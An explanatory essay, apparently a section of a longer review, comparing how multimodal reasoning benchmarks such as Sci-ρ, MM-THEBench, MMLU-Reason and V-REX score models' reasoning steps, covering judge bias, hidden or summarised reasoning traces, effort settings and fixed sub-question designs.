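The experts' score is stricter than the fused score. If a trace misses the second of eight steps and covers the other seven, the experts' score is 1/8, while the share of steps covered is 7/8. Jin and colleagues report that the automatic and human scores generally rose and fell together, and that the experts differed moderately from one another. The paper describes the agreement in words and charts but gives no correlation.

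The check gives some reason to trust the program's comparison of a trace with a reference. It gives much less reason to trust the references, because the experts used them too. If a model solved a problem by a method that nobody had annotated, both the experts and the program would give its trace a low score, and this would count as agreement.

A better check would ask experts to grade some traces without any reference, then see which valid solutions the automatic score had marked down.

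### Replacing GPT-5.4 as the judge

*Sci-ρ* (also written Sci-Rho; Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) provides more precise evidence on the choice of judge. The benchmark has 606 problem templates in five school science subjects, and each template produces ten versions with different numbers, shapes or colours. GPT-5.4 judged the reasoning steps of five models, including its own.

A judge may favour text it wrote itself, a bias known as self-preference. To check for this, Azmi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same GPT-5.4 traces with the same instructions. The table starts with the subject where F1 fell most. The last column shows the change in worst-case F1, which is the lowest F1 among the ten versions of each problem, averaged over the problems.

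| Subject | F1, GPT-5.4 as judge | F1, Gemini as judge | Change in F1 | Change in worst-case F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 89.4 | 84.8 | −4.6 | −9.1 |
| Mathematics | 88.0 | 86.5 | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Biology | 81.1 | 80.0 | −1.1 | −5.3 |
| Chemistry | 93.4 | 93.2 | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Physics | 92.2 | 92.4 | +0.2 | −2.5 |

Weighted by the number of templates, F1 fell by about 0.9 points and worst-case F1 fell by 2.5 points. Worst-case F1 is more sensitive because a single harsh decision on one of the ten versions can lower it.

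Switching the judge between GPT-5.4 and Gemini changes the scores only slightly for most subjects, but it reverses the order of computer science and mathematics. GPT-5.4's reasoning scores higher in computer science when GPT-5.4 is the judge, and higher in mathematics when Gemini is.

GPT-5.4 gave its own traces a higher F1 than Gemini gave them in four of five subjects. This could be mild self-preference, or Gemini could be a stricter judge. To tell the difference, Gemini would also have to re-score another model's traces. If that model's F1 in computer science also fell by 4.6 points, the cause would be strictness. If it didn't change, self-preference would be more likely. Azmi and colleagues re-scored only GPT-5.4's traces, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

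They argue that self-preference should be weaker here than when a judge picks the better of two essays, because the judge only compares steps with a worked solution. The bias would also have to be much larger to affect their main comparison, since GPT-5.4 leads the other four models by at least 9.9 points in every subject.

Comparisons between models with close scores are less reliable. In MME-CoT, GPT-4o is both the judge and one of the models under test, and it leads QVQ by 2 points on F1. The computer science result shows that changing the judge can move a score by more than that, although it involved different models and questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have an advantage on MM-THEBench because it drafted the references. It also has the highest step F1 there, but the benchmark's developers warn against reading this as superior reasoning.

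It is hard to say whether the judge affects scores more than the prompt does. GPT-4o gained 13.5 points on MMMU-Pro when the prompt left room for reasoning, but that gain was in answer accuracy, while the changes in Sci-ρ are in F1. The closest F1 figure comes from the calculation for CRYSTAL, where writing eight matching steps instead of five would raise the score by 21 points. That is more than four times the largest change in average F1 in Sci-ρ, but it is a hypothetical best case on a benchmark with a different scoring method.

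### Judging a picture from text

Switching judges may not reveal an error that neither judge can detect. MM-THEBench's judge, Qwen3-32B, receives only text, and the paper acknowledges that this "may limit fidelity to the actual multimodal evidence".

StepSTEM's judge, like MME-CoT's, can pass a misreading if the reference doesn't mention the misread detail. This is more likely when the model takes a different route from the reference. Suppose the café photograph also shows a receipt for €13, and the only reference step is to read the total from it. A model ignores the receipt and writes that there are two coffees at €2 and three teas at €3, which also makes €13. All the counts and prices are wrong, but the arithmetic and the answer are right. The judge doesn't see the image, so it has no evidence of a mistake.

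A cautious judge may also make the opposite error and reject a model's correct description as invented because the annotators left it out.

MM-THEBench reports that when experts repeated 300 of the judge's evaluations, answer accuracy differed by less than 1%, and it describes the differences in the more detailed scores as small. But the experts followed the same procedure as the judge, so if they also worked without the images, they would have missed the same errors. Similar averages can also hide disagreements, because 20 steps wrongly accepted and 20 wrongly rejected would cancel out.

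A judge that sees the image may misread it, so *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, withholds the images by default and has the judge rely on the reference answer. In *VERDICT* (2026), one model sees the image and rates how well it supports each step, while another checks whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps.

Even a judge that receives the image may not use it. Researchers can test this by editing the image and checking whether the verdict changes. But *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that a judge might use the image and still miss the edit, so it would wrongly appear to have ignored the image. Researchers can instead leave the image unchanged and put a visual error in the reasoning trace. In the café example, they could change "three coffees" to "four coffees" in a correct trace and check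 whether the judge rejects that step when the reference gives only the total.

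## Grading reasoning without a step-by-step prompt

Without a step-by-step prompt, a benchmark can grade the chain of thought that reasoning models write by default. This works best with open models, because the leading developers now hide the full chain of thought. A benchmark can also leave the chain of thought ungraded and give every model the same series of short questions.

### Unprompted traces in MM-THEBench

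*MM-THEBench* has 1,340 questions from eight existing sets, on subjects such as mathematics, charts, spatial puzzles, computer interfaces and videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference steps, and annotators spent about 120 hours checking and revising them. Each question has 4.17 steps on average, and each step has a label for knowledge, perception, reasoning or a combination. These three categories contain 17 narrower types, such as counting, reading text and arithmetic.

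Besides matching steps with the reference, the judge works through a checklist for each question. One item is whether the model correctly counts the capybaras on an adult's left. If the trace fails an item, the judge marks the failure as either an error or an omission, a difference that recall doesn't measure.

The researchers tested 14 models. For ten of them, the judge graded the reasoning that the model or its API returned. The reasoning of the other four, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, was hidden, so the researchers gave them a step-by-step prompt that asked them to write out their steps in the reply.

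The table shows results on the questions with images.

| Model | Text graded | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | Its own trace | 70.6 | 23.4 | 58.3 | 31.8 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | Its own trace | 62.5 | 21.4 | 54.2 | 29.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Probably a summary | 61.1 | 25.6 | 53.6 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted explanation | 67.9 | 39.6 | 59.2 | 46.2 |
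| o3 | Prompted explanation | 65.6 | 37.5 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted explanation | 67.3 | 39.9 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

Each of the four prompted models has a higher F1 than any of the other ten. The gap probably has more to do with the kind of text graded than with the quality of the reasoning. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-235B have almost the same recall, so GPT-5's 14-point lead in F1 comes from precision. By a rough calculation, both models matched about 2.4 or 2.5 reference steps per question, but Qwen's text had about ten steps and GPT-5's about six. Qwen's trace includes false starts and checks, while GPT-5's text is an explanation written for a reader.

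The splitting method may also make long traces look worse. The judge's instructions suggest splitting a trace into 3 to 10 steps, but if a trace is too long for the judge to process at once, a program first cuts it at words such as "Wait". The judge then splits each piece separately, so the total can be much higher than 10.

According to the paper, the correctness of the traces "lags significantly behind" the accuracy of the answers, so the traces don't faithfully explain the models' decisions. But Qwen3-VL-235B lost only about 6% of the checklist's points to errors, so most of its unmatched steps are probably repetition, checking or harmless detail. A precision of 23% therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the steps are wrong.

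### How often errors go with wrong answers

Fewer than 15% of traces that led to a right answer contained an error on the checklist, compared with more than 30% of traces that led to a wrong answer. Perception errors were the most common kind overall, and many concerned the positions of objects.

For eight models, the paper also gives the share of answers that were wrong when the trace had a perception error or a reasoning error. These are five of them:

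| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong with a perception error | Wrong with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 29.4 | 48.5 | 80.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38.9 | 59.4 | 85.2 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 37.5 | 64.9 | 83.3 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6 | 36.9 | 59.1 | 68.8 |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 46.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 |

In all eight models, answers were wrong more often when the trace had a reasoning error, and the difference is statistically significant in five. The paper's claim that perception errors "rarely lead to wrong answers" is too strong, because about half or more of the answers were wrong when the trace had a perception error.

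The scoring may also account for some of the extra harm from reasoning errors. Every checklist includes a reasoning item on whether the trace sufficiently supports the final answer. The judge knows the correct answer, so it can count a wrong conclusion itself as a reasoning error. A misread number that leads to a wrong total might then count as both kinds of error. The researchers could avoid this overlap by leaving the conclusion out of the checklist when they compare errors with answers.

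### Rating traces without reference steps

*MMLU-Reason* (Tie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rates reasoning traces without comparing them with a reference. GPT-4o scores each trace from 0 to 10 on its relevance to the question, its relevance to the answer, and the consistency of its steps. The benchmark has 1,083 difficult questions about logic, mathematics, space and time, code, maps and science. Its prompt for reasoning models still includes "Please think deeply before your response", so the traces aren't completely unprompted.

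The paper gives accuracy for six reasoning systems but trace scores for only two. One is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the other, GPT-4V describes the image and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, works from the description.

| Subject | Claude, accuracy | Claude, consistency | Combined system, accuracy | Combined system, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 35.7 | 9.07 | 35.7 | 6.18 |
| Mathematics | 45.8 | 8.40 | 47.6 | 7.82 |
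| Space and time | 51.0 | 8.97 | 48.0 | 7.60 |
| Code | 21.3 | 9.30 | 22.7 | 7.94 |
| Maps | 34.0 | 8.43 | 22.7 | 6.42 |
| Science | 43.9 | 8.73 | 45.5 | 7.81 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that models with more accurate answers can still produce flawed, wordy or incoherent reasoning. They note that the combined system is more accurate than Claude in several subjects, though its traces score lower and are roughly four to seven times as long. But its leads over Claude in mathematics, code and science are only two to four questions each. The paper also reports a 2.8-point lead in logic, which does not appear in the main results shown here. There is stronger evidence that two systems can be about equally accurate and get very different trace scores.

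The researchers also sorted the flaws in Claude's traces by type on a smaller set of 106 questions. Contradictions made up 41.5% of the flaws, overthinking 20.5%, irrelevant material 18.5% and repetition 16.2%. These figures don't measure how many correct answers came with a flawed trace, which would be the most direct evidence for the paper's conclusion.

A high trace score doesn't mean the reasoning is right, either. Claude has its highest consistency score in code, where it gets only 21% of the questions right. A physics example in the paper shows how this can happen. A block sits between two springs, one four times as stiff as the other. Someone pushes the block a distance x against the softer spring and lets go. The task is to find how far it travels the other way, y, as a fraction of x.

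The far ends of the springs are free to move, so only the spring that the block is pressing against a wall stores energy. Setting the two energies equal gives

½kx² = ½(4k)y², so y/x = 1/2

Claude instead assumes that both springs store energy on both sides, which gives y/x = 1. Its steps are relevant and follow from each other, but they start from a misunderstanding of the apparatus. The paper doesn't report scores for this trace, but a judge could reasonably give it high marks on all three criteria. A reference step stating which spring stores the energy would expose the mistake.

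At least one apparent case of sound reasoning with a wrong answer is a mistake in the answer key. The question asks for the area between three curves, and Claude answers 12 − 9/(2 ln 2), or about 5.5. The paper marks this wrong and gives 24 − 9/(2 ln 2), or about 17.5. But the region fits inside a rectangle with an area of 12, so 17.5 is too large, and Claude is right.

### Effort settings and length limits

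When no prompt asks for steps, researchers still have to decide how much a model may reason. Many models have an effort setting that controls this. According to OpenAI, its possible values range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and the model also reasons longer on harder questions. GPT-6.2 Astra does not support "none". Google Cloud describes thinking levels for Gemini 3 and a token budget for earlier models.

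More effort can improve an answer and still lower a step score. Suppose a question has four reference steps. At low effort, a model writes six steps and matches three of the four. At high effort, it checks its work, writes fifteen steps and matches all four.

| Effort | Steps written | Steps matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| High | 15 | 4 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

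MME-CoT counts any correct step towards precision, so a high-effort trace could score higher than a low-effort one. Reasoning effort can therefore change a ranking, much as the prompt can.

Length limits can also affect the result. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, the output limit covers both the reasoning and the reply. If the limit is 4,000 tokens and the model uses 3,900 on reasoning, it has only 100 left for the answer. A benchmark might then mark the answer wrong because the model ran out of tokens.

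MM-THEBench used each developer's recommended settings and switched reasoning on where possible. Many people use the models this way, but one developer's default may allow far more reasoning than another's. A fairer comparison would test each model at several effort levels and report the number of reasoning tokens with the score. Developers generally charge for these tokens, so researchers can often count them even when they can't read them.

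### What developers show

None of the three largest American developers offers the full reasoning trace as a standard option. OpenAI's reasoning models use internal reasoning tokens before they respond, according to its *Reasoning models*. OpenAI doesn't expose the raw tokens but provides summaries for some models. Google also offers summaries of Gemini's "raw thoughts". One of Google's interfaces, described in its *Gemini thinking*, provides an encrypted record of each reasoning step and sometimes a summary.

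| Developer | What a user can read | What a user can set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, on request | Effort, with levels that depend on the model |
| Anthropic | A summary or nothing; nothing is the default on newer models | Effort and a limit on total output |
| Google | A summary, on request, which may be empty | A thinking level, or a token budget on older models |

Anthropic has changed its rules on how much reasoning its models return since researchers built these benchmarks. According to its October 2025 guide, *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models returned a summary written by another model. Tie and colleagues could therefore grade Claude 3.7's full trace. MM-THEBench lists Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models with accessible traces, but its researchers graded summaries unless they had arranged special access.

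By July 2025, Google was also offering summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. MM-THEBench treated Gemini's reasoning as invisible and used a prompted explanation instead. So it probably graded Claude on a summary and Gemini on a reply to a step-by-step prompt, although summaries were available for both.

The workaround of asking a model to write out its reasoning may also stop working. Anthropic warns that several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, may refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in a reply. An ordinary request for a worked solution may still be fine, but MME-CoT's instruction to "include all your intermediate reasoning process" resembles the requests Anthropic describes closely enough that researchers should check for refusals before using it.

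### Why a summary isn't a trace

A summary can raise or lower a step score without any change in the reasoning. Suppose a model working on the café problem first counts two coffees, then corrects the count to three and solves the problem. It also mentions the round table and a window. Its full trace has eight steps, five of which match the five reference steps.

One summary might read, "There are three coffees and two teas. Using the prices on the board, the total is €13." Three of its four steps match the reference. Another summary might keep both prices and leave out everything else that isn't in the reference.

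| Text graded | Steps | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Summary without the prices | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Summary with the prices | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model did the same reasoning in every case. Both summaries omit the miscount, so a benchmark that checks for errors would miss it, and the F1 depends on which details the summary keeps. When a separate model writes the summary, as it does for Claude, the score partly measures that model's work. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its method of summarizing could change, which might change a model's score even if the model stayed the same.

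Summaries also make it harder to tell how reasoning length relates to errors. MM-THEBench found a correlation of only 0.09 between the length of Claude Opus 4.1's traces and its reasoning errors, compared with 0.23 for InternVL3.5-241B, and suggests that Claude controls overthinking better. But if the paper measured the length of Claude's summaries, it may have missed most of the variation in how long Claude reasoned. A weak correlation also isn't unique to Claude, since the open model GLM-4.1V-Thinking has one of only 0.05.

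Comparing full traces only with other full traces would solve the problem, but it would exclude most of the leading models. Researchers could include those models by asking every model for a written explanation and grading only that. But this would measure how well models explain their answers, and scores would again depend on the prompt's wording.

### Set questions in V-REX

*V-REX* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reasoning trace with multiple-choice questions. Annotators broke each problem into a chain of two to six questions, ending with the problem itself. The benchmark separately tests planning (choosing a useful question to ask next) and following (answering the questions in the chain).

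One picture shows a traffic accident, and the final question is who is mainly responsible. In the planning test, the model sees this question and picks the most helpful sub-question from a list. A question about the condition of the two vehicles is helpful, while one about the number of vehicles is a distraction. The test then gives the model the correct answer to whichever sub-question it picked, and the model picks another.

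In the following test, the model gets the helpful sub-questions one at a time and picks an answer to each. Its own answers, including any mistakes, stay in the conversation.

Both scores are the share of correct choices before the final question. If a chain has four questions and the model gets two of the first three right, its score is 0.67. Fan and colleagues tested 32 models, including these:

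| Model | Planning | Following |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.1 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.6 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| InternVL3-9B | 73.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.1 | 71.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 51.2 | 66.1 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 48.0 | 66.6 |

Larger models generally do better on both tests. Among the eight models with 7 to 10 billion parameters, planning scores span 25 points, while following scores span only 6. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that models of similar size differ most in planning.

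Differences in the prompts may explain part of that. The planning prompt requires the letter of the chosen question on the first line and allows reasoning only after it, while the following prompt has no such rule. An ordinary model therefore has to choose a sub-question before writing any reasoning, but can reason before answering one. Some planning errors may also be formatting errors.

Models trained to reason can think before writing the first line of their answer, but this doesn't always help. On planning, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-2B scores 16 points higher than the ordinary version, while the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B scores 4 points lower. Running both tests with the same answer format would show how much of the difference in spread comes from the prompts.

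Models also recovered more often from mistakes in planning than from mistakes in following. GPT-5 still got the final question right 84% of the time after at least one planning mistake, compared with 54% after a mistake in following. All 12 of the larger models with published results show the same pattern. The design makes this likely, because a bad choice in planning gives the model a true but unhelpful fact, while a wrong answer in following leaves a false statement in the conversation.

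### What set questions gain and lose

V-REX makes models easier to compare. Every model answers the same number of questions, so none can gain by writing more. The answers are letters, so grading doesn't require a judge or a method of splitting text into steps. The benchmark also works for models with hidden reasoning, because it grades only their choices. Effort settings can still affect those choices.

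The main drawback is that the annotators have already broken the problem down. In the planning test, a model only has to pick out a good question among distractors, which is easier than generating one. The test of following requires no planning, so a model that would never check the condition of the vehicles on its own could still get full marks.

The supplied questions also change the final answers. Fan and colleagues compared accuracy on the final question with and without the earlier steps. These are four of the models with 7 to 10 billion parameters:

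| Model | Final question alone | After planning | After following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.1 | 57.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.3 | 64.4 | 67.5 |
| InternVL3-9B | 57.4 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.9 | 68.3 | 61.5 |

Across all eight models of this size, accuracy rises by an average of 5.6 points after planning and 7.4 after following. Fan and colleagues conclude that exploring a problem in steps helps models solve it. The gain after following is better evidence for this, because the model gets sub-questions but has to answer them itself. In planning, it also gets correct answers. A model told that there are three coffees no longer has to count them, so some of the gain after planning may come from the extra information.

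The ranking also depends on the kind of help. InternVL3.5-8B is sixth of the eight models on the final question alone, first after planning and last after following. Judging by the percentages, there are only about 350 final questions, so small differences mean little, but InternVL3.5-8B's 10-point lead over Qwen2.5-VL-7B after planning is probably too large to be chance. A fixed set of sub-questions gives every model the same help, but some models benefit more than others.

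V-REX has the same problem with alternative solutions as benchmarks with reference steps. Its planning test accepts only one sub-question at each step, so a model could lose a point for choosing a different one that also leads to the answer. V-REX tried to prevent this by instructing GPT-5, which wrote the distractors, to avoid useful sub-questions. People could check whether this worked by trying to solve the problems with the distractors.

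Having models write their own sub-questions before they see the list would be a useful addition. It would show whether models that choose good questions from a list can also come up with them. The written questions would be harder to score consistently, because researchers would need a judge to decide whether they were helpful.
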